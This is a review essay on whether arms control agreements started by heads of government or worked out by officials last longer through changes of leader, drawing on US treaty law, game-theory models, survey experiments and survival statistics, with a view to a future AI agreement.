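# Leader-Driven and Bureaucracy-Driven Arms Control Agreements: Which Last Longer, and What This Means for an AI Agreement

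## What is being compared and how durability is measured

An arms control agreement is a deal between governments, often rival ones, about weapons or armed forces. It may cap the missiles each side can keep, ban a type of weapon, or let one side's inspectors count warheads on the other's bases. The U.S. Code defines the term broadly, as the inspection, limitation, reduction or elimination of armaments "of all kinds" under international agreement, plus the systems countries set up to check on each other. The most widely used definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. It starts from the interests potential enemies share in avoiding an unnecessary war, arming at lower cost and risk, and limiting any war that does occur. *Defining Arms Control* (2009), by Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, compares their definition with others that have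 been forgotten. The loosest, by Robert Bowie, covers any deal in which several powers regulate part of their military capability or potential, which would include a cap on launchers or a rule about AI in weapons.

Heads of government started some arms control agreements in letters, private talks or summit meetings, while officials in ministries, armed services and technical agencies worked out others. Whether one kind more often outlasts the politicians who signed it depends a good deal on how one sorts the agreements and what one counts as surviving.

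### Four stages, and where a summit comes in

An agreement passes through four stages. Someone proposes it, someone negotiates the terms, the governments choose a legal form, and someone carries it out by exchanging data, receiving inspectors and arguing over complaints for as long as it lasts.

American procedure deliberately separates these steps. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), the staff manual chapter better known as the Circular 175 procedure, bars officials from even exploratory talks on a treaty or other significant agreement until the Secretary of State, or an officer the Secretary has authorised, agrees in writing. Officials need separate permission to sign. Unless they asked for both permissions at the start, they submit a second request and clear it with the department's lawyers, its congressional office and any other agency with a large stake, such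 as Defense or Commerce.

Mike Albertson, a former US official, took part in the talks on New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (2026), he says people picture two leaders shaking hands on a platform, but a real negotiation takes a team of about a hundred people from different agencies, including lawyers, diplomats, verification engineers, and analysts who know the other side's forces. In his account, a treaty then provides data and dialogue. The two sides exchange declarations of what they have, and their officials meet on a fixed schedule, even when relations are bad, because the text requires it.

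A summit can take place at any of the four stages, and it looks much the same in public each time. Two presidents may propose an idea that no ministry has studied. They may meet halfway through and settle the one number that is blocking the delegations. They may sign a text that officials finished weeks earlier, because a meeting was already scheduled. Or they may meet years later to extend or repair an agreement that their predecessors signed.

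The signature is no better as evidence of who thought of the terms. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the basic rulebook for agreements between states, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers may perform every act of concluding a treaty without showing written authority. A leader's signature therefore proves only that the state consented.

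So agreements have to be sorted by the first two stages. An agreement is *leader-driven* when its first proposal and main terms came from heads of government or their personal envoys. This includes deals made through a *back channel*, meaning secret talks between such envoys that bypass the official negotiators. An agreement is *bureaucracy-driven* when these came from officials of ministries, armed services or technical agencies. It is *mixed* when leaders started or unblocked it and agencies then wrote and ran it.

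Nearly every important agreement could be classed as mixed, because a leader approves it and officials draft its text. The U.S. Code's *Negotiation management* section puts all US arms control negotiations under the Secretary of State "under the direction of the President", so the President has formal authority in every American case. Routine approval therefore should not count as a leader's contribution. A mixed agreement needs evidence that a leader did something without which the talks would not have begun or would have failed, and that agencies then did the rest. This evidence comes from memoirs and from records that governments release late, and historians can reasonably disagree about it, so a few borderline agreements could go into either of two groups.

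### Three legal forms

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties 1969* defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. In American legal usage, the word covers only agreements that the Senate approves. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, distinguishes three forms of American commitment.

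| Form | Binding in international law? | Who must agree on the US side | How a US president ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (US sense) | Yes | Two-thirds of the Senate, then the president | Gives the notice that the treaty requires; in modern practice usually without asking Congress |
| Executive agreement | Yes | The president, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers | Alone, unless the statute or treaty behind it sets limits |
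| Political commitment | No | The president, though Congress has at times disputed this | Alone, at any time |

Treaties in the narrow sense make up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the World War II era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Arms control is a partial exception, because the *Policy formulation* section of the U.S. Code bars the government from accepting militarily significant limits on American forces except through a treaty or, as Mulligan explains, further legislation. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles took effect through legislation. A president who wants binding limits on weapons therefore needs the approval of either the Senate or both houses, and without it has to settle for a political commitment.

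Political commitments appeal to governments largely because they are easy to make. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission in 2025 that such commitments offer flexibility with minimal procedure. They can still put pressure on governments, as the 1975 Helsinki Accords did. But Albertson points out that governments mostly cannot share classified data without a legally binding agreement. This makes it hard for a political commitment on arms control to support the detailed exchanges that let each side check the other.

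In law, a Senate treaty is not much harder to leave than the other two kinds of agreement. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress mostly ended treaties together through the 19th century. In 1899 the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own, and over the 20th century that became the normal practice. Members of Congress have sued several times, but courts have so far dismissed the cases without ruling on who holds the power to end treaties.

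The dispute between Congress and the president over who can withdraw from treaties has since grown. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory. President Trump gave notice in 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared that the power to leave treaties belongs exclusively to the president. Congress responded in 2023 with a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. It was the first statute of its kind, and no court has tested it.

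A new American president can therefore withdraw from all three forms of agreement without Congress, except in the few cases where Congress has tried to restrict withdrawal by law. Binding agreements often impose a waiting period that political commitments lack. When the Trump administration announced in 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, the statute authorizing US membership required a year's notice, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal before the year was up.

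An agreement's legal form is separate from its origin. Leaders can produce a Senate treaty, and officials can produce an informal arrangement. If leader-driven agreements tended to be political commitments and also tended to end early, their legal form might be part of the reason.

### Three measures of durability

*Durability* here means how many years an agreement stays in force, how many years the parties comply with it, and how many changes of leader it outlasts. An agreement can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

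The first measure is whether the agreement is legally in force. It counts from entry into force, which may come long after signing or never. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that some agreements a president signs never take effect for the United States. Counting from entry into force will therefore give different lifespans than counting from signing, and it leaves out every agreement that failed before taking effect.

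The second is whether governments keep it. A state can remain a party on paper but stop behaving like one. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* calls the United States a "de facto non-Party" to the UN's 1992 climate convention during 2025, when it was still bound by the convention but skipped key meetings and did not submit a mandatory emissions report. Conversely, Mulligan reports that Washington has applied a maritime boundary agreement with Cuba through a series of two-year arrangements since 1978, although the Senate never approved it. Compliance is harder to establish than legal status because the evidence is often secret and each side judges the other's conduct. Congress requires the executive to list every question about whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements with the United States, but that list gives only one party's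 view of the others.

The third is whether the agreement outlasts a *change of leader*, meaning the replacement of the head of government in a state that is party to it. (For China and the Soviet Union, this means the party leader, who holds or held the real power.) Years in force are a poor substitute, because an agreement between two rulers who each stay in power for 20 years can last that long without a change of leader.

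Some changes of leader also test an agreement more severely than others. A vice-president who succeeds a president of the same party usually keeps the same backers. In a *change of governing coalition*, the new leader relies on different domestic supporters and may have campaigned against the agreement. Surviving two changes of governing coalition is a harder test than surviving four changes of leader within the same coalition.

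### Four ways to end

Agreements also end for different reasons, and only some of them reflect badly on how the agreement began. A new leader may withdraw. One side may break the terms, and Article 60 of the Vienna Convention (English text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987) lets the other party to a two-sided treaty treat a serious breach as grounds for ending it. The agreement may expire on a date fixed in its text, as New START did on 5 February 2026 after its ten-year term and the one five-year extension it allowed. Or the parties may replace it with a later agreement on the same subject.

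Treating expiry, replacement, withdrawal and breach as the same kind of ending would be misleading. An agreement that expires on schedule has lasted as long as its makers intended, and a replacement often means that cooperation continued under a new name. Withdrawal is the clearest sign that a successor did not feel bound. Breach is harder to classify because the side that formally leaves may be reacting to the other side's cheating, as when the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. An expiry is close to a withdrawal if the text offered an extension and a new leader refused it.

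### The counting rule

To compare agreements, we record, for each new leader of a state that is party to the agreement, whether that state kept the agreement, altered it or saw it end under that leader. If it ended, we also record who ended it and in which of the four ways. We stop counting when the agreement ends, then divide the number of endings by the number of leadership changes.

One state's exit rarely ends an agreement with many members, so the record has to follow each state separately. The United States left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump, while the agreement continued. The record also has to show who ended an agreement, so that a new president is not blamed when the other side left.

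The list of agreements to which the rule applies is uneven. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress as well as binding agreements. The US Government Accountability Office's *International Commitments* (2026) found that the department reported 311 in total between October 2023 and March 2025, and called for more timely and complete reporting. Congress also exempted non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which are the quiet arrangements between services that would count as bureaucracy-driven. The ones outsiders know about are probably those that lasted long enough for someone to write about them, which would make bureaucracy-driven agreements look more durable than they are.

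Suppose that four successive new leaders keep a hypothetical agreement A and the fifth withdraws. Agreement B is newer and has been through only one change of leader, and the new leader kept it. A ended at 20 percent of leadership changes (one in five) and B at zero percent (none in one), which makes B seem more durable.

B has merely had less chance to fail, and A also had no failures after its first successor. If each new leader had a 50% chance of staying in the agreement, B would have a 50% chance of its current record, while an agreement like A would reach its fifth successor only one time in sixteen. A's record is therefore decent evidence against that degree of fragility, but B's is almost no evidence either way. B also hasn't ended yet, and *survival analysis*, the statistics of how long things last, is designed to handle such cases.

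The remedy is to report the raw counts and add them up across many agreements. Ten agreements like B, with no endings in ten changes, would be some evidence of durability, because if the true risk were 20 percent at each change, all ten would survive only about one time in nine. This calculation assumes that each agreement's fate is decided separately. But a new president can withdraw from several agreements in a day, as Trump did with the memorandum of 7 January 2026 that ordered the United States out of the climate convention and many other agreements and organisations. Ten endings of that kind are closer to one event than to ten.

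## Why a promise may or may not outlive the leader who made it: theory and experiments

Counting leadership changes can show whether an agreement survived them but not why. No court can force a government to honour a limit on its missiles, so an agreement between rivals lasts only while people on each side have some reason to keep it. Some theories focus on the leader's reasons, and others on those of the officials and legislators who remain after the leader leaves.

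### Punishing the leader and sparing the country

Much of the theory of cooperation between rivals starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or cheat. In arms control, cooperating means staying within the limit and cheating means secretly going over it. The political scientists McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), use these payoffs for one round:

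| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 for A, 3 for B | 1 for A, 4 for B |
| A cheats | 4 for A, 1 for B | 2 for A, 2 for B |

Each side scores higher by cheating, whatever the other side does (4 instead of 3 if the other complies, 2 instead of 1 if it cheats). In a single round, both therefore cheat and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 3.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the countries play repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff today. The more patient the government, the closer *d* is to 1. Each country cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again, a strategy known as the grim trigger. A country that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *d*) today. A country that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The two are equal when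 *d* is 1/2. When *d* is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and cheating 7, so the deal holds. When *d* is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.3, so it collapses.

This version has no leaders, so a country that cheated under one government is still punished under all later ones. McGillivray and Smith add leaders and citizens. Each leader gets the country's payoffs plus a bonus, *V*, for every round in office. After each round the citizens see what happened and either keep their leader or install a new one, which lowers their own payoff by *K*. Foreign partners refuse to cooperate with any leader who has cheated a cooperating partner, but they start afresh with that leader's successor.

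If citizens keep a leader who cheats, they get 2 a round. If they replace the leader, they get 3 a round from the next round on. The extra 1 a round is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today, so they will replace the leader whenever *K* is no larger than that. The limit on *K* is 1 when *d* is 0.5 and 9 when *d* is 0.9.

The leader can foresee this. A leader who cooperates gets 3 + *V* in every round. One who cheats gets 4 + *V* once, loses office, and then gets only the 3 that everyone receives once the successor restores cooperation. Cooperating is the better choice when *d* is at least 1/(1 + *V*). If *V* is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 1/2 under the grim trigger. Leaders who badly want to stay in office can therefore cooperate even when they care little about the future.

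But citizens at that low threshold, whose *d* is 1/11, gain only 0.1 from restoring cooperation, so they will remove a leader who cheats only if they lose almost nothing by doing so.

The citizens may even want their leader to cheat. They get 4 in that round, replace the leader, and go back to 3, so they gain whenever *K* is below 1. They replace the leader even though they wanted the cheating, because the partner will not deal with that person again. Earlier work on "audience costs", the political damage leaders suffer at home for breaking their word, mostly could not explain why voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise that they also wanted broken.

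### Leaders who are easy or hard to remove

When both countries can easily remove their leaders, cheating should be rare and the quarrels that follow it short. If one of the two leaders is hard to remove, the threshold for cooperation goes back to 1/2. A dictator who cheats stays in office, and relations stay bad until the dictator dies or loses power. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan. The Gulf states cut economic ties after King Hussein declined to enforce sanctions on Iraq following the 1991 Gulf War. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered his son money and trade, although Jordan's policies seem to have changed little.

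McGillivray and Smith's later paper, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005), allows for misread signals and for deeper or shallower cooperation. In this version, leaders whom citizens can easily replace can commit to deeper and more reliable deals. Their book, *Punishing the Prince*, applies the idea to trade, sovereign debt, sanctions and crisis bargaining. For trade, it also includes data on what happens when leaders change.

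In McGillivray and Smith's theory, partners cooperate with a new leader from the first round, so a change of leader can end a dispute but never a working agreement. This result depends on their assumption that partners trust a leader who has no record. If partners judge each leader only by that leader's own conduct, ten years of compliance under one president earns the next one no credit, and the agreement may not survive if partners distrust new leaders.

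The threat of removal is also weaker than the model requires. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) cites a Pew Research Center survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. An open breach would get more attention than the treaty did, but a quiet one might do a president no political harm.

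Leaders who are about to leave office are a bigger problem. A second-term US president cannot run for re-election. If *V* is set to zero, the threshold rises to 1 and no leader is patient enough to cooperate, because cheating brings 4 now and the successor will restore cooperation anyway. Partners do better to hold the whole country responsible when a leader is about to leave. McGillivray and Smith acknowledge that their strategy beats the grim trigger only if leaders value office more than the difference between a cooperative outcome and a hostile one.

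Partners also have to carry out the punishment. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, argues that voters weigh the drawbacks of a harsh response against the risk that leniency will damage their country's reputation and encourage others to cheat. They tend to prefer compromise when those drawbacks look large, as they would if the alternative to compromise were an arms race.

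Direct evidence for the removal mechanism is thin, partly because leaders who expect to lose their jobs for cheating will mostly not cheat. McGillivray and Smith tentatively offer the example of John Major's Conservatives, whose support fell by about 15 points after Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992. But currency traders had forced Britain out in a humiliating defeat, so it is hard to know whether voters were punishing the broken commitment or the defeat.

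### Officials, budgets and routines

McGillivray and Smith assume that one leader both chooses and carries out policy. They leave open whether partners should instead hold a cabinet, a party or a whole bureaucracy responsible. This is a large omission for arms control, because a working agreement has inspectors, a budget and a calendar of data exchanges.

Such an agreement continues unless a new leader decides to end it, often over the objections of the officials who know it best. Routine contact also prevents misreadings. Partners who exchange data all year are more likely to recognise that a late notification is only late, whereas under the grim trigger a single misreading can end cooperation for good.

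However, officials do not always want an agreement to last, and leaders can get rid of those who do. Shortly after Congress approved the 1972 SALT I agreements, which limited US and Soviet missiles and missile defences, the Nixon administration began what Kreps and colleagues call a "purge" of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It did so partly to placate hawks, politicians who favour a tougher line towards rivals. Military chiefs can also limit what an agreement covers. Nixon did not seek a ban on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads, partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, would not support one.

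I therefore expect officials to be good at protecting an agreement from neglect but much less able to protect it from a president determined to end it. If so, a change of governing coalition should do far more damage than an ordinary succession. Leeds and Mattes have tested this distinction on alliances.

### Tying a successor's hands

Leaders can anticipate their successors and plan for them. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes 2012) studies this in military alliances from 1945 to 2003. A defence pact commits future governments to close military cooperation with the ally, while a consultation pact leaves them more discretion. Governments were more likely to choose a defence pact when their potential successors disagreed with them about the alliance and when they expected to lose power soon, unless the drawbacks of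 binding the successor were too great.

In arms control, the nearest equivalent of a defence pact would be an agreement with detailed obligations, inspections and a Senate vote. The comparison is loose, because allies share an enemy while arms control partners are usually each other's enemies. It also depends more on the political consequences of abandoning an agreement than on the legal ones, which are slight for a US president.

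Mattes's finding also complicates any comparison of survival rates. If governments write their strongest agreements when they most fear their successors, those agreements will face the most hostile successors. Simply counting which agreements survived would then make strong terms look less protective than they are.

### Paying the sceptics

In Kreps and colleagues' model, a strongly dovish president has to concede more than a hawkish one to get a treaty through the Senate. The president and a few specialist senators know whether the rival can be trusted, but the senator whose vote decides the matter does not. That senator can trust a hawk's treaty, because a hawk would not cut weapons if the rival were likely to cheat. A strongly dovish president, who puts less weight on military strength, might want the cuts even then, and so needs an endorsement from a specialist known to be tough. The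 specialist can demand something in return, usually extra defence spending on things the treaty does not cover.

An endorsement that the president has paid for still carries information. A specialist who knew the deal to be unsafe would demand much more, so other senators can judge the deal by the size of the payment. Kreps and colleagues call the dove's extra cost the ratification premium, and they trace it through two pairs of agreements:

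| Agreement | President | Main price | Outcome in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | New submarine and bomber programmes, which Nixon wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | A rise of about 4 percent in defence spending | Carter withdrew it in 1980 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Little beyond assurances | 95–0 |
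| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear arsenal | 71–26 |

Carter came close to meeting the sceptics' demands for more defence spending. He had planned a real increase of 3 percent, but Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, asked for 4 to 5 percent. Carter announced a larger figure on 12 December 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan about two weeks later, and after that no increase would have been enough. Bringing sceptics into the talks early had not helped much either. To please Senator Henry Jackson, the leading critic, the administration had let his protégé, General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs on the delegation. Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing summit, and Jackson compared the treaty to appeasement at Munich.

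Obama negotiated at length with Senator Jon Kyl, who withdrew his support in November 2010. Obama kept offering the spending package and used it to win over another Republican, Bob Corker.

These are only four cases, and the presidents' reputations were not the only difference within each pair. For example, Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and Republicans made large gains in the 2010 midterm elections. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisan hostility and sincere hawkishness are almost impossible to tell apart from the outside. They also find no significant difference between Democratic and Republican presidents in ratification rates for all major US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties since 1945, although both treaties that failed, SALT II and the 1996 nuclear test ban, came from Democrats.

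The premium's effect on durability is less clear. Senators who bargained over a treaty and publicly endorsed it have some reason to defend it later, and a deal made through a back channel has fewer such defenders. But once the money is in the budget, the senators have what they wanted, whatever happens to the treaty. The only two recent treaties to enter into force don't settle the question. New START ran to its final expiry date, through a change of governing coalition, but the Moscow Treaty, which had a low premium, also lasted until New START replaced it. Where polarisation raises the premium, the model implies that Democratic presidents in particular will look for ways around the Senate, such as executive agreements.

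### Political upheaval and bargaining skill

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval often makes an arms control deal possible. On her account, agreements become more likely when domestic volatility in one country (a change that could shift its foreign policy) makes others less sure what it will do. Her data set has about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

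This can happen in two ways. In the first, which Vaynman calls hedging, friendly states that had relied on informal restraint start to doubt each other, so they write down the rules and add some light reporting. In the second, which she calls risking, hostile states that were sure the other would cheat become less sure, which makes a deal worth trying, but only with intrusive inspections. A government that was 90 percent certain its rival would cheat might now put the chance nearer 50 percent, which gives it a reason to inspect even though it still has no reason to trust the rival. Her opening example is the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which US officials negotiated while arguing about whether Gorbachev's leadership meant to cooperate.

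Vaynman explains why agreements begin and what monitoring they include, but her account is also relevant to how long they last. If a political opening made an agreement possible, another change of leader could close that opening. Inspections reduce this risk because each side can check whether the other's new leader is complying instead of relying on trust.

Lisa Baglione's book *To Agree or Not to Agree* (1999) argues that leaders' own bargaining strategies decide whether arms talks succeed. Carter's record fits this quite well. He inherited a nearly finished SALT II text from the Ford administration and set it aside to seek deeper cuts. The treaty he eventually signed reached the Senate in 1979, just as relations with Moscow were deteriorating, and a quicker settlement might have avoided that timing. Skilled bargaining can explain why an agreement exists, but it gives no particular reason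 for the agreement to last, because the bargainer eventually leaves office.

### Where the predictions conflict

None of these authors set out to compare agreements that leaders began with agreements that officials began. Extending their arguments to the two routes gives roughly the following:

| Explanation | Leader-driven agreement | Bureaucracy-driven agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Partners punish individual leaders | Safe while the signer wants to stay in office; the successor starts afresh | The same, since partners hold the leader responsible for policy |
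| Officials and routines persist | Fades unless agencies take it over | Survives indifferent successors, but not determined opponents |
| Signers bind their successors | Lasts if the signer feared the successor and wrote strong terms | Officials expect to keep their posts, so they have less reason to write strong terms |
| Presidents pay sceptics | Cheap for a hawk; few defenders if the leader kept legislators out | Military support comes early, but senators may still want payment |
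| Upheaval opens the way | Likelier after a political shift; needs inspections to last | Suits states that already cooperate and need only light reporting |

The sharpest disagreement is over what happens when a new leader takes office. If partners start afresh with each leader, succession does no harm, and it matters little who began the agreement. But if agreements last because officials maintain them, succession endangers any agreement run mainly from the outgoing leader's office. The most useful test would be cases in which a leader-driven agreement had no agency supporting it and the leader then left.

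Whether a promise survives also depends on how partners respond to a new leader. In McGillivray and Smith's account, partners cooperate with the new leader at once, whereas in Vaynman's, the change makes them doubtful, and rivals with doubts need inspections. A leader-driven agreement with no means of checking compliance would survive the change of leader on McGillivray and Smith's account but probably fail on Vaynman's.

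### Does a reputation belong to the leader or the state?

McGillivray and Smith's theory depends on foreigners judging leaders as individuals. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whether people do this in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018). In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether the same leader had been in charge then, whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and how strong A was. Respondents then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

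Respondents put the chance that A would stand firm at 35 percent if it had backed down before and 80 percent if it had stood firm. Most of this effect remained after a change of leader. Standing firm in earlier crises still added 35 points when they had happened under a different leader. A leader's own record added about 24 more points for leaders with complete control and 16 for those with very little.

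A second experiment, in February 2015, gave new respondents a detailed scenario of a confrontation between the United States and Iran. A record of standing firm raised estimates of Iran's resolve by 34 points. The extra weight of the leader's own record was smaller than in the first experiment, but it was again larger for a powerful leader (11 points) than for a weak one (5 points).

So respondents held both the state and the leader responsible, the state more heavily, and gave the leader more weight when the leader had more say. If governments reason the same way, they will treat a president's personal promise as depending more on that president, and a text that several ministries worked out as belonging to the country. That would favour bureaucracy-driven agreements when leaders change. But this extrapolates from experiments that measured *resolve*, meaning willingness to stand firm in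 a crisis, and a state can be resolute in a crisis and still cheat on a missile limit.

Danielle Lupton's later chapter *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* reports another survey experiment on how people judge a new leader, with similar results. The only background factors that consistently mattered were the state's reputation and its interest in the disputed issue, and both interacted with what the new leader went on to say and do. This suggests that new leaders inherit part of their predecessors' record, rather than starting with a clean slate as in McGillivray and Smith's model.

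### Do publics back a hawk's deal more than a dove's?

According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because nobody would suspect a lifelong anti-communist of being soft on communism. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, using survey experiments about a US president and China. They described the president as a hawk or a dove, and then as either withdrawing troops or keeping the existing policy. In their summary for a general audience, Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban*, withdrawing troops raised disapproval by 35.4 points for a dove and 12 points for a hawk.

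Conciliation was therefore unpopular under both kinds of president, but the hawk lost less support. Mattes and Weeks found two reasons. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate. The hawk's advantage remained whether China responded with friendship or exploited the gesture.

This helps a hawkish leader start an agreement, and it may help the agreement last, because a hawkish successor would be attacking a deal that their own side made, and a dovish successor would probably like it anyway. That is an extrapolation, since respondents were asked only whether they approved of the president who made the gesture. Reagan, a hawk, signed the INF Treaty, but a later Republican president took the United States out of it.

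A hawk's reputation can be a handicap abroad, since the other side may suspect that a friendly gesture is a trick. A hawk's past language can also cause trouble at home. *The Cost of Dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram 2025) uses a nationally representative sample of Americans to study what happens when politicians dehumanize an adversary and later need to cooperate with it. It argues that such language makes the public less able to think strategically about security cooperation, especially when Republicans use it.

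### Trust between leaders who meet

Marcus Holmes, in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), draws on neuroscience to argue that leaders can judge each other's sincerity better in person than from letters or reports, because people read intentions from expression and tone. Nicholas Wheeler, in *Trusting Enemies* (2018), argues that face-to-face meetings can create trust between the leaders of hostile states, and that this trust changes how each interprets the other's military moves. Both books use Reagan and Gorbachev as a leading case.

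The evidence comes from case histories, and leaders usually meet when both already want something from the meeting. That makes it hard to tell how much the meeting itself contributed.

Even if Holmes and Wheeler are right, personal trust is harder to pass on to a successor than anything else that might hold an agreement together. It lasts only while both leaders are in office, and it may not extend to the rest of either government. In Wheeler's example of India and Pakistan, the prime ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif met at Lahore in February 1999 and signed a declaration that included steps to reduce nuclear risk. Within months their armies were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, and in October the Pakistani army overthrew Sharif.

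Trust can also weaken an agreement by making formal safeguards seem unnecessary. When senators complained that the 2002 Moscow Treaty had no verification system of its own, the Bush administration replied that inspections under an older treaty were sufficient and that warmer relations with Russia justified confidence. Kreps and colleagues quote Senator John Kerry calling the Moscow Treaty "as flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered.

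### What survey respondents can tell us about governments

Renshon and colleagues caution that such experiments are better at showing that an effect exists, and in which direction, than how large it is in real life. A short scenario draws attention to the facts the researchers chose, which may exaggerate the influence of those facts. Respondents also have little at stake, which may reduce that influence. The researchers expect officials to reason more carefully than the public and so to separate leaders from states even more sharply. But they did not test officials, and they acknowledge that expert knowledge might replace this kind of inference altogether.

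Respondents in these studies are unusually well informed about the case they are judging. In the 2014 experiment, 82 percent of respondents, offered a bonus for correct answers, recalled all four facts that the researchers had varied. By contrast, real voters had hardly heard of New START. Results about approval are therefore more useful for the rare agreement that the public argues about than for a quiet arrangement between two navies.

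Survey experiments can't test some of the rival explanations. They can measure what people think of a leader's promise, but they can't reproduce the influence of an inspection agency with twenty years of files or a senator who has just won $85 billion for the nuclear arsenal. If officials and legislators are what keep agreements in force, experiments on the public will tend to miss their role and overstate the importance of leaders.

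## Statistical studies of how long agreements last

Lawyers and political scientists have studied thousands of agreements and hundreds of changes of leader to see what ends and what continues. Their results can be used to test several of the reasons why leader-driven or bureaucracy-driven agreements might last longer.

### Counting agreements that have not ended yet

The average lifespan of agreements is hard to calculate because many are still in force. In an invented set of ten agreements, four ended, one each in its first, second, fourth and fifth year. Three have lasted the full five years. The other three are still in force, but two are only two years old and one is three.

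Six of the ten agreements are still in force, but this does not show that 60 percent survive five years, because three of the six are less than five years old. Excluding those three leaves three survivors out of seven, or 43 percent, but discards the fact that the excluded agreements have survived so far. Averaging the lifetimes of the four that ended gives about three years and ignores the six still in force.

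Survival analysis includes each agreement in the calculation for as long as researchers could observe it. Statisticians call an agreement *censored* if it was still in force when observation ended.

| Year | In force at the start of the year | Ended during the year | Share that got through the year | Estimated share surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 89% | 80% |
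| 3 | 6 (two young ones have dropped out) | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 5 (another has dropped out) | 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 48% |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by that year's share. The estimate for five years is therefore 48 percent. With so few agreements, a single failure changes the estimate a lot. If the one that failed in year five had survived that year, the estimate would be 64 percent. The estimate also depends on the young agreements failing at the same rate as the older ones did at the same age, which may be wrong if politics has changed since then.

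The *hazard* is the share of agreements in force that end in a given year. In year four it is one in five. Studies of real agreements mostly estimate how much some feature, such as a Senate vote, raises or lowers the hazard.

### Senate treaties and executive agreements, 1982–2012

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019), the largest study of this kind, tests whether treaties approved by two-thirds of the Senate outlast executive agreements based on an act of Congress. Legal scholars disagreed about which was the firmer promise. Oona Hathaway had argued that a president can leave a treaty more easily, while Lisa Martin had argued that a president who makes the effort to win the Senate vote shows foreign partners that the promise is serious.

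Nyarko studied the 7,966 agreements in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's yearly catalogue, that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. About 5 percent were treaties. He counted an agreement as ended if it was missing from the next year's catalogue. About 20 percent ended during the period, after 7.3 years on average. That average is a poor guide to how long agreements last, because it leaves out the 80 percent that were still in force.

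He then fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical trials:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk that an agreement ends in year *t*, *x* is a feature of the agreement (1 for a treaty, 0 for an executive agreement) and β measures how much that feature matters. The baseline risk can vary with age in any pattern, but the model assumes that the feature multiplies it by the same amount at every age. Nyarko added controls for the president who signed, the subject (197 labels, which he merged into 38 groups), the partner country, the share of Senate seats held by the president's party and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress. One version replaced the seat share with a score for how easily the president could get measures through the Senate.

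Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version. In the published article, a treaty's estimated risk of ending in any year is about 0.3 times that of a comparable executive agreement.

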